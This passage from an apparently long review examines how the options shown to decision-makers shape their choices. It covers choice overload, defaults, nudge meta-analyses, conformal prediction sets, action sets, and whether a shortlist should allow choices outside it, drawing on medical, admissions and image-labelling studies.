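The new trial made choosing between the drugs easier. The researchers picked drugs with similar benefits, risks and dosing schedules, and specified how the patient should take each one. They told the doctors to assume that the options cost the same and that there was no single right answer. Doctors who wanted to prescribe a drug could then pick any of them without having to justify the choice. The 1995 study gave less detail, so its doctors may have drawn on their own experience with each drug and found the decision harder.

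The alert in the back pain case may also have worked as a recommendation. A doctor who sees three anti-inflammatories and one opioid may infer that the hospital prefers anti-inflammatories. Altinger and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors mentally grouped the options and were influenced by the size of each group. But showing three or four alternatives instead of two made no clear difference. The share who switched was 55% with two, 59% with three and 55% with four.

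Random clicking cannot explain the whole result. A doctor who clicks at random will choose an alternative half the time when there is one alternative and two thirds of the time when there are two. In the back pain case, only 30.5% switched when there was one alternative, so at most 61% of the doctors can have been clicking at random. Adding a second alternative would then raise the share who switched by at most about 10 percentage points, but it rose by about 25. In the osteoarthritis case the rise was only about 10 points, so random clicking could account for more of it.

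These design differences do not fully explain the reversal in the osteoarthritis case, which was meant to be similar in both studies. Medical practice had changed in the 29 years between them, and the original result may have been a fluke or specific to the doctors in that study. Altinger and colleagues report that Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, had already failed to replicate it.

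The newer trial is better evidence because the researchers registered it and used two cases. But it was still a survey about imaginary patients, all with bone, joint or muscle problems. It also measured whether doctors changed the plan, and a change doesn't always help the patient. Switching from an opioid to a safer drug often does help, but the researchers designed the cases so that keeping the existing plan would also be reasonable.

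### What reviews of choice overload found

Psychologists call it "choice overload" when having more options makes people less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. In the best-known example, which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers could taste jams at a stall. About 30% of those who stopped at a display of six later bought jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24.

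Later experiments often failed to find that having more options hurts. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. But the results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others.

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain this variation in a 2015 review. They found that a larger set of options is more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, for instance because time is short, or when people do not know what they want. The effect also depends on whether people have to choose something or are only browsing. People who already know what they want can benefit from a longer list, which is more likely to include it.

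These findings suggest that designers should not set a single maximum number of options. A lorry driver who knows that fatigue would be dangerous can quickly find treatment B in a list of ten, if the list states which treatments cause fatigue. A newly diagnosed patient who has never thought about fatigue may struggle to choose even between A and B. Statistical methods can shorten a list to the options most likely to be right, but they do not make the remaining options easier to compare.

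### Order and grouping

People are more likely to pick options near the top of a list, but this effect is hard to measure because designers usually put the best options there. A weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, happened to avoid this problem by listing new economics papers in an order unrelated to their quality. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Daniel Feenberg and colleagues found that readers were about 30% more likely to view and download the paper at the top, and researchers were about 30% more likely to cite it later.

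Many of these readers were professional economists, so expertise does not remove the effect. Feenberg and colleagues thought busy people were reading only the first few titles. A 30% increase would raise a 10% chance of opening a paper to only 13%. Little is at stake in opening a paper, whereas a patient choosing between options A and B would probably read both before deciding.

Grouping can matter as much as order. Altinger and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which David Tannenbaum and others asked doctors to choose treatments for imaginary patients. One version of the list put the more aggressive drugs together on a single line and gave each of the milder options, which the researchers preferred, its own line. This grouping made doctors 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive drug, even though every option was still available.

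A hospital could design the list to reduce unnecessary prescriptions, and a drug company could design it to sell more of its products. The doctor would see nothing false in either case.

### Defaults

In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Scott Halpern and colleagues tested how a preselected answer affects choices on an advance directive, a form that records what treatment a person wants if they later become unable to decide. They gave 132 patients with serious lung disease one of three versions of the form. One had comfort already ticked as the main goal of care, another had extending life ticked, and the third had neither ticked. Patients could change the answer on any version.

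| Version of the form | Patients who chose comfort |
|---|---|
| Comfort already ticked | 77% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% |
| Extending life already ticked | 43% |

Changing which option was already ticked shifted the share who chose comfort by 34 percentage points. These patients were seriously ill and the question was about their own deaths, so they probably cared about the answer. Some may have had no settled view and taken the tick as a suggestion from the clinic. Others may have found the question too unpleasant to think about for long. In both cases, the form would give a relative or a patient preference predictor only weak evidence of what the patient wanted.

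Leaving every box blank avoids steering people in this way, but some may then skip the question. A clinic can require an answer, although that forces a choice on patients who would rather let their doctor decide.

Experts may override a default more often for some people than for others. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Alex Albright of bail in Kentucky, where a reform set a recommended default for each defendant based on a risk score. Judges could override the default, and they imposed harsher conditions than it recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, so the reform widened racial differences in detention. A default can have a large average effect and still fail to protect the people whom the decision-maker is most inclined to treat differently.

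### The dispute over nudges

Changing the order of options or the default is a nudge, Thaler and Sunstein's term for steering people's choices without banning any option or making it much more expensive. In a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges. On average, a nudge changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of this size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two thirds.

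The review found signs of publication bias. Suppose 20 teams test a nudge that does nothing, and one gets an impressive result by luck. If journals publish only that study, readers will think the nudge works. Small studies make this worse, because their results vary more by chance.

In their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data using a method that estimates how many unimpressive results are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations, which would raise a share of 50% to about 52%. They considered the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

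Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos partly avoided this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining the full records, including unpublished trials, of two American organisations that run nudge trials with government agencies. The 126 trials involved 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed much of the gap to publication bias.

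The 1.4-point average is the most trustworthy of these, but most of the trials behind it tested letters and emails, and few changed a default. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a pre-ticked box on a medical form. Barnabás Szászi and colleagues objected to averaging such different things at all, because a nudge can have a large effect in one place and none in another. A hospital that wants to know the effect of its own default would learn more by randomly varying it than from any of these averages.

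### Evidence for and against each option

Some researchers want software to help people without giving an answer. In *Beyond Recommendations*, a paper about pilots who have to divert a flight, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that many AI systems give a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision process. The pilots on the Cheyenne flight, for example, needed help comparing the risks of two routes, but the software gave them only one route.

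Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanations in AI, proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In this approach, the person picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then do the same for other answers. Developers usually have a system make a recommendation and then explain it. Miller thinks the system shouldn't start with a recommendation, because the explanation then supports the system's answer when the person needs to compare several.

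A standard measure of evidence shows how this could work. Let h be a possible diagnosis and e a finding, such as fever. The strength of the evidence is

P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

This is how common the finding is among patients with the disease, divided by how common it is among the rest. A ratio above 1 counts in favour of the diagnosis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. (Statisticians often use the logarithm of the ratio, so that they can add up separate pieces of evidence.)

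Suppose 60% of patients with a disease have a fever, compared with 20% of those without it. The ratio is 3, so fever supports the diagnosis. Normal blood pressure occurs in 30% of patients with the disease and 60% of the others, a ratio of 0.5, which makes the diagnosis less likely. If the two findings are unrelated apart from their link to the disease, the ratios multiply to 1.5 for a patient with both, raising a prior risk of 20% to about 27%.

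An ordinary system would show the doctor only the 27%, or recommend a test. An evaluative one would show both findings and their ratios. The doctor might then remember that the patient had taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever, or blood pressure tablets, which would make the normal reading less reassuring. Doctors can add private information like this more easily to separate pieces of evidence than to a final number.

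In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Thao Le, Miller and colleagues compared showing people a recommendation with showing them evidence for and against each answer. People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

This kind of display takes longer to read, and a doctor who never considers the right diagnosis will not ask for evidence about it. The evidence can also influence people's decisions, because the system still selects which findings to show and in what order.

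### Pointing out the relevant facts

Software can help in an even more limited way by pointing out a few important facts in a long file. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, give the example of software that highlights parts of a job application for a manager. The manager can check each fact against the original, whereas a language model's summary may contain errors.

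The choice of which facts to show also carries information. For example, suppose software can show a doctor only one fact about each patient. If the patient takes blood thinners, as 10% of patients do, it shows that, and otherwise it shows the pulse. A doctor who knows this rule and sees a pulse can conclude that the patient doesn't take blood thinners. A doctor who doesn't know the rule will still think there is about a 10% chance that the patient does. Guo and Spiess call the doctor who knows and uses the rule "sophisticated" and the other "naive".

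In Guo and Spiess's mathematical model, software designed for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. The ideal rule for sophisticated users can also be impractical to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for people who take each fact at face value.

A simulation tested which facts software should highlight, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. When the software could highlight up to ten facts, choosing them separately for each home cut the losses from wrong estimates by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. More facts can make a naive reader's estimates worse because some are misleading in a particular case, such as an extra bathroom in a home that is cheap for other reasons.

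No people took part in the simulation, and the model assumes that the designer wants the same result as the user. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with different aims could mislead people by leaving out the most relevant facts, even if every highlighted fact was true.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

Scores and highlighted facts come from models, and another equally good model might have produced different ones. Lee and colleagues tested whether such differences affect decisions at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on how likely the university was to admit similar applicants in the past. They used the score to help decide which applications to read early or give more attention, but it did not determine who was admitted.

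The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. This let them test the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a worse one.

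Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher one and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. There was also no consistent sign that larger gaps between the scores had larger effects.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model they saw. They are probably right that there was no large effect, but the university admitted so few applicants that a small one could still matter. Given the margin of error, the higher score might have raised the chance of admission by as much as one percentage point. For applicants with a 4% chance, that would be an increase of about a quarter.

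The officers depended less on the score than Vinas and colleagues' doctors did on the labels, perhaps because the officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. The score also did not recommend a decision, and the officers already had their own way of judging applications. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a risk score likewise had little overall effect on judges' decisions before trial. But experts who have other information can still be influenced by a score. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, although they used the scores less over time.

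The experiment did not test whether it helps to show people how uncertain a model is. The officers saw a single score and did not know which model had produced it. To test this effect, the university would have to show some officers both scores, or a range such as "5 to 8", and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw only one score. An officer who saw that the models disagreed might read the application more carefully, or might use whichever score matched their first impression.

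## How can a system work out which options to show?

A range such as "5 to 8" would give an admissions officer more information than a single score, but someone has to decide how wide to make it, just as someone has to decide how long to make a shortlist. A fixed list of the three most likely answers is too long when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, and too short when it spreads the probability across many. Several statistical methods let the length of the list vary from case to case.

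### Conformal prediction

The best known of these methods is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s. It uses an existing model rather than solving the prediction problem again, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains, and turns the model's output into a prediction set with whatever coverage the designer wants, such as 90%.

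Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard version, which has three steps:

1. Score each possible answer as one minus the model's probability for it. A high score means that the model considers the answer unlikely.
2. Take past cases with known answers and note the score of the right answer in each. For 90% coverage, set the cut-off so that about 90% of these scores fall at or below it.
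3. In a new case, list every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a hospital does this and gets a cut-off of 0.75. A patient then arrives short of breath, and the model considers four diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
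| Collapsed lung | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The doctor sees a list of two. If the model had put pneumonia at 0.90, the list would have contained nothing else.

To see why this gives the right coverage, suppose the hospital used 99 past cases and set the cut-off at the 90th lowest score. The right answer for the new patient also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new patient is like the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is on the list.

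In general, with n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Let X be the patient's record, Y the right answer and C(X) the list. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate, because the cut-off comes from how the model did on real cases. A poor model produces longer lists. But the past and new cases have to be alike, so if the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to admit sicker patients, it needs a new cut-off.

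The simple score can leave the list empty when the model is uncertain, which is when the doctor most needs suggestions. If the model gives ten diagnoses a probability of 0.10 each, for example, they all score 0.90 and none makes the list. Other scores add up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the one being scored, so an uncertain model produces a long list. Both experiments described below used RAPS, a refinement of this idea that is also designed to keep lists short.

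### Limits of the coverage guarantee

Higher coverage requires longer lists. If the hospital wanted 95% coverage, the cut-off might rise to 0.92, and the list would also include the blood clot. At 99%, the cut-off might be 0.97, and the doctor would see all four diagnoses, which is safe but doesn't help her choose between them. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that conformal systems are judged by how short their lists are, since the designer fixes the coverage in advance.

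Coverage is also an average over all cases, so it can be much lower for some groups. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have common illnesses, and the list contains the right answer for 760 of them, or 95%. The other 200 have rare illnesses, and the list contains the right answer for 140 of them, or 70%. Overall coverage is still 90%.

The same problem affects lists with only one answer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues that these still need checking, even though the model seems sure. They are often more accurate than other lists, but only because the model's own confidence is informative, and the coverage guarantee does not apply to them separately. This matters for methods that aim to produce more one-answer lists, such as the one in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025). It favors them because a list of two or more may need a person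 to step in, which is expensive.

A hospital can also use too few past cases. With only nine, it must set the cut-off at the highest of the nine scores to get 90% coverage. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of nine cases the hospital might have used, but the hospital has only one set. There is about a 13% chance (0.8 to the power of nine) that the hospital's real coverage is below 80%. With 999 cases, real coverage would be between 88% and 92% about 95% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the guarantee sounds the same for any number.

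### Experiments with people

Good coverage is useful only if people can pick the right answer from the list. Cresswell and colleagues tested this with 450 members of the public on three tasks: recognising objects photographed from strange angles, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers gave the two kinds of list about the same coverage.

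On all three tasks, people did better with conformal lists than with lists of three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of shorter lists from the benefit of seeing when the model was unsure. The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up on the emotion task, a less efficient method increased the average length from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

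Cresswell and colleagues compared people with the model alone, but did not test showing people only its top answer. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight points more than people achieved with the conformal lists. The model was also more accurate on the Wikipedia task. People were more accurate than the model only at recognising objects, and there they were more accurate even without help. When the model was bad at recognising a type of object, such as bandages or batteries, its lists tended to make people worse at it too.

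Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did show some people a single top answer. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the 16 images had distortions such as blur, snow or frost. A quarter of the people got no help, and the others saw the model's top answer, its top ten, or a conformal list. They could also search for labels that the model had not suggested.

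| Images | Average length of conformal list | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, undistorted, shorter lists | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard, distorted, shorter lists | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, longer lists | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Across all the images, people got 41% right without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a conformal list. These averages depend on the mix of images. If most had been easy, as they might be in everyday use, people would probably have been most accurate with the top answer alone.

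On the hard, distorted images, the model's top answer was almost always wrong, while the conformal lists contained the right label about 90% of the time. But people using the lists found the right label only about half the time. Where the lists averaged 91 labels, people without help did just as well, at 52.2%. The distortions also broke the assumption that new cases are like past ones, so coverage stayed high only because the lists grew so long.

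The top-answer and top-ten displays included the model's confidence in each answer, but the conformal lists did not. This may partly explain why the lists did worse on easy images. A list of pneumonia and heart failure looks the same whether the model's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30 or 0.43 and 0.42. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a list is therefore not well defined. A doctor who has examined the patient may do better with both the list and the probabilities.

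Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, propose using conformal lists to choose between experts. Their method collects initial answers from several people, drops anyone whose answer is not on the list or who tends to get that kind of case wrong, and combines the remaining answers. In simulations based on real people's image labels, this worked better than choosing experts at random or following the majority. But it requires a record of each expert's past mistakes, and nobody in the simulations chose from a list.

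### From a list of diagnoses to a decision

A doctor has to treat the patient as well as name the illness, so the most likely diagnoses may not be the ones that matter most. A blood clot in the lung can kill quickly, so leaving it off the list could be dangerous even if its probability is only 0.10.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, give a rule for this. For each action, let I be the worst harm if the right answer is on the list and O the worst harm if it is not. If the list misses the right answer with probability at most α, and O is greater than I, the expected harm can be as high as

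I + α × (O − I)

If O is not greater than I, the limit is simply I. The doctor should choose the action with the lowest limit.

Suppose the doctor can start treatment at once, with a worst harm of 2 if the patient has pneumonia or heart failure and 100 if it is a clot. Scanning for a clot first has a worst harm of 5 in every case, because of the delay. If the doctor considers only the diagnoses on the list, immediate treatment looks better. But with α at 0.10, the expected harm of immediate treatment could be 2 + 0.10 × 98, or 11.8, so the doctor should scan first. If the worst harm from an unlisted illness were 20, the figure would be 3.8 and immediate treatment would be the better choice.

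The derivation assumes that the coverage holds for this particular patient, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee. Even so, Wang and Dobriban found that a method based on the rule reduced critical mistakes in tests on medical diagnosis.

Choosing a treatment adds another difficulty, because the choice changes what happens to the patient. A system might give a range of likely outcomes for each treatment. For example, with 100 patients and two treatments, the ranges for each treatment might be wrong for 10 patients, with no patient in both groups. If the wrong ranges are all too optimistic and doctors pick whichever treatment looks better, they may pick the treatment with the wrong range for all 20 patients. The ranges for each treatment have 90% coverage, but the ranges for the chosen treatments would then have only 80%.

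*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) defines coverage in terms of the treatment that the decision rule would select. In simulations and a test on data from an email-marketing experiment, this method gave better results than methods that ignored how the action changed the outcome. It assumes that people choose the action with the best worst case, but a patient who will accept some risk for a better chance of recovery would choose differently.

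### Action sets and the wildfire game

Some decisions come in a series, and each one changes the situation for the next. When firefighters put out one part of a fire, for example, they change the fire they have to deal with next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such decisions that gives people an action set, a shortlist of possible next actions.

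An AI rates every possible action on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The system lets the person choose any action rated within ε of the best one. If four actions have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves two and an ε of 0.2 leaves three. At an ε of 0 the person can only do what the AI rates highest, and at 1 they can do anything.

Straitouri and colleagues choose ε by testing different values on real people. Their search divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tests the middle of each, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any part of the range that does much worse than the best one, splits each remaining part in half and tests again with more rounds. This works only if similar values of ε give similar results. To ensure this, the system adds a small random bonus to the rating of every action except the best. Otherwise, a tiny change in ε could add an action to every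 list it had narrowly missed.

The researchers tested the method on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some of the neighbouring healthy ones. The system faded out the burning tiles that were not in the action set, and players could not select them.

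With the best setting, an ε of about 0.08 to 0.12, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that such complementarity is unusual when the AI is much better than the people, as it was here. Players could choose only when the AI rated several actions almost equally, so they could not overrule it when it was confident.

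The players and the AI saw the same board, so the gain did not come from private information about the fire. Small differences between the AI's ratings were probably unreliable, and people were better at choosing between options with similar ratings.

The gain over the AI was small. A 2.31% reduction in burned tiles saves less than one tile in a game that would otherwise lose 40. Picking the best of many settings also tends to slightly exaggerate that setting's advantage, because luck affects which one scores best. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game and that the method may not work as well elsewhere.

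Tuning could be a bigger obstacle than the size of the gain. The researchers could test bad values of ε over thousands of rounds because nobody got hurt. A hospital could not do that with patients, and might have to start from past records or simulated cases. Deciding what counts as a good result would also be harder for a hospital than for the researchers, who could count burnt tiles.

### Treatments that the data cannot separate

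In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) start from past records. They noticed that different algorithms trained on the same medical data often recommend different treatments for the same patient. This can happen when two treatments work about equally well, so that small details of the algorithm determine which one it recommends. They propose listing every treatment that the data cannot show to be worse than the best one.

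One version of the method estimates a range for each treatment's average result in similar patients. It finds the treatment whose range has the highest lower end, then keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches that level. Applied to the three treatments from earlier sections, it might give this:

| Treatment | Estimated recovery | Range | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 66% to 74% | Yes |
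| B | 66% | 61% to 71% | Yes |
| C | 40% | 35% to 45% | No |

The system shows an option if its range reaches 66%, the lower end of A's range. It keeps B, whose range goes up to 71%, and drops C, whose range stops at 45%. The doctor and patient can then choose between A and B based on fatigue, cost or anything else that isn't in the records.

This list is right only by chance. B is on it because its recovery rate was uncertain, and the data did not cover fatigue. With ten times as much data, the ranges might shrink to 69% to 71% for A and 65% to 67% for B. The method would then drop B, although the lorry driver who must avoid fatigue still needs it. A designer who wants to allow for patients' preferences could instead keep every treatment within a chosen distance of the best, as an action set does, or include side effects in the result.

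The value of a list also depends on how the doctor chooses from it, which Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe with a choice function. Nobody knows this function in advance for a new list, so they suggest two stand-ins. One assumes that doctors pick at random, and the other that they pick in the same proportions as in the past, such as A for 60% of patients, B for 20% and C for 20%.

| List | Recovery if doctors pick at random | Recovery if they pick as in the past |
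|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| A, B | 68% | 69% |
| A, B, C | 58.7% | 63.2% |

By these measures, adding an option with a lower estimated recovery rate always makes the list look worse. The measures leave out private information, the main reason to offer a choice. When fatigue also counts, as in the earlier calculation, offering both A and B can be better or worse than giving everyone A, depending on how often patients pick the wrong option.

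Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested their methods on records of 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, with six possible doses of a hormone that stimulates the ovaries. The methods listed several doses for most patients. As the researchers made the method more selective, it dropped high doses first and kept middling ones. A doctor could use such a list to pick the lowest dose that works and reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. An algorithm designed only to maximise the number of egg follicles would not account for that risk.

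They also used 32,480 accident records to advise on massive blood transfusions. Estimated survival was similar under all the methods and close to that under the doctors' own decisions. The method they selected left the choice to the doctor for 15% of new patients. No doctors used the lists in either case, and the estimates assume that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and the result.

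### Shortlists for people who make mistakes

All of these methods judge each option separately, by how likely it is to be right or how well it should work, and do not consider whether people will confuse it with another option on the list. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of confusion mathematically. In its model, an algorithm reduces a long list to a few options, and a person picks one. The person sometimes misjudges which option they would like best, and the algorithm's ranking may differ from theirs.

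Their first example is a traveller called Alice, who must choose one of three routes. Only route 1 is good for her. She would rank the routes 1, 2, 3 if she judged them correctly, but 10% of the time she mistakenly puts route 2 first. She never thinks route 3 is better than route 1.

| Routes shown | How often Alice picks route 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 90% |
| 1 and 2 | 90% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% |
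| 2 and 3 | 0% |

An algorithm that ranked the routes as Alice does would show her routes 1 and 2, which does not help her at all. One that ranked route 3 above route 2 would show routes 1 and 3, and she would always choose correctly. She therefore does better with an algorithm that ranks routes 2 and 3 differently than she does.

A list of options is useful when an algorithm doesn't know which route each traveller needs. If it knew that route 1 was best, it could simply recommend it. Suppose half of travellers are like Alice, who needs route 1, and the other half need route 3 but sometimes confuse it with route 2. If the algorithm cannot tell the two groups apart, any single recommendation will be wrong for at least half of the travellers, whereas a list of routes 1 and 3 lets everyone get the right route.

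Song and colleagues prove that this pattern is quite general. Swapping two options in the algorithm's ranking helps the person if both are among those they value least, but hurts them if one is their favourite. When only the favourite has any value, the worst algorithm puts it last, while the best puts it first and ranks the others in reverse order, so that the option the person is most likely to choose by mistake comes last.

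A shortlist can easily do harm if the algorithm is unsure which option is the favourite. If the algorithm shows Alice routes 1 and 3 with probability q and routes 2 and 3 otherwise, she gets the right route with probability q, so the shortlist helps her only if q is above 90%, her success rate without it.

Dropping the second-best option can also hurt when it is nearly as good as the best. Suppose route 2 takes one minute longer than route 1, and route 3 takes an hour longer. When Alice chooses between routes 1 and 2, she makes a mistake 10% of the time and loses 0.1 minutes on average. If she were slightly less careful and mixed up routes 1 and 3 2% of the time, she would lose 1.2 minutes on average when choosing between those two. For similar reasons, Song and colleagues find that disagreement between the algorithm and the person tends to do harm when it concerns options near the top of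 the person's ranking, or when the person's judgement is very poor. Disagreement is more likely to help when one option is much better than the rest and the person is reasonably good at recognising it.

These results require a model of how people make mistakes. One is the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × d), where d is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order and φ measures how accurate the person is. When φ is 1, a ranking with one pair in the wrong order is about 37% as likely as the correct ranking, and a ranking with two is about 14% as likely.

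One shortlist often has to serve many people. If 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have the opposite, the list with the highest average benefit ignores the minority, who may do worse with it than they would choosing on their own. Song and colleagues show that adding some randomness to the list can help. If an unusual option appears now and then, the few people who want it benefit a lot, and most of the others will see that it is not for them and ignore it.

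If people care only about getting their favourite, a list of everyone's favourites benefits every group, as long as it leaves out at least one option. In the three-treatment example, that list is A and B.

Song and colleagues also simulated menu choices using the real sushi rankings of about 5,000 people. A restaurant could offer only three of five kinds, and people's choices included random errors. As people became more accurate, a shorter menu eventually benefited fewer of them, because they needed less protection from their own mistakes and more often missed a favourite that was not on it. The menu with the highest average benefit also left more people worse off than a menu of the top three from the most common ranking.

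The simulation assumes that the restaurant knows how common each set of preferences is, that everyone values their favourite equally, and that menu order has no effect. The experiments on list order make the last assumption doubtful. A real curator would also need to know which options people confuse, and it could learn this only by letting some people choose from the full list.

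## Should people be able to choose something that is not on the list?

A strict menu allows only the listed options, while a lenient menu also lets people choose something else. In the main experiment to compare the two, the strict menu did better. A list with 95% coverage leaves out the right answer in one case in 20, and a strict menu then guarantees a mistake. A lenient menu lets people avoid that mistake, but it also lets them reject a list that contains the right answer.

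### An experiment with and without "Other"

For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 image labels from 2,751 members of the public. Each of the 1,200 images showed one of 16 things, such as a dog, a knife or a truck, with visual noise that made it hard to recognise. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier that produced the lists.

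The strict version offered only the labels in a conformal prediction set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let people pick a label not on the list. The researchers tested every list the method could produce for each image, so they could compare the two versions at any level of coverage.

The strict version was more accurate across all the settings that gave competitive results. The difference faded only when the lists became so short that many were empty. When a list was empty, both versions let people choose from all 16 labels. The strict version therefore also allowed free choice, but only when the model found no label likely enough to list.

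Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a lenient list works well only if people learn when to trust it and when to look elsewhere, whereas a strict list does not require this skill. They compare strict lists to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is imperfect because a list can exclude an answer for being unlikely, even if choosing it would not be dangerous.

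The researchers called for tests with professionals such as doctors, but neither those tests nor an independent replication seems to have followed. The closest successor is the wildfire game by Straitouri and colleagues, but no version of it let players see the shortlist and choose something outside it, so it does not show what effect that option would have had.

### Gains and losses from the exit

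An exit helps when the list is wrong and the person finds the right answer elsewhere. It hurts when the right answer is on the list and the person leaves anyway. Let c be the coverage, s the accuracy of strict users when the right answer is listed, l the accuracy of lenient users in the same cases, and m the accuracy of lenient users when it is not listed. Leaving aside empty lists, the strict version is better if

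c × (s − l) > (1 − c) × m

Suppose the list includes the right answer in 95% of 1,000 cases, or 950. Users who must choose from the list find the right answer in 90% of those 950 cases, or 855. Users who can choose something else find it in 86% of them, or 817. They also find it in 60% of the 50 cases where it isn't listed, which adds 30 correct answers and brings their total to 847. In this example, letting users choose something that isn't on the list results in eight fewer correct answers.

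These figures are invented because the paper shows the accuracy of the two versions only in graphs. Its appendix offers an explanation for the result. At every setting, lenient users found an unlisted right answer less often than they missed a listed one.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of letting users choose an answer that is not on the list, since strict users also miss right answers that are on it. In the example, lenient users miss 133 listed answers and strict users miss 95, so the freedom to choose other answers accounts for only 38 of the lenient users' errors. If strict users were right 88% of the time instead of 90%, that number would fall to 19 and the lenient version would do better, yet the appendix's comparison would still be 30 against 133. The experiment is good evidence that the strict version did better, but the appendix only partly explains why.

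One likely reason is that the noise affected both people and the classifier. If an image was so hard to recognise that the classifier left out the right label, people probably struggled with it too, so being able to choose a label outside the list wouldn't have helped them much.

### The monotonicity assumption

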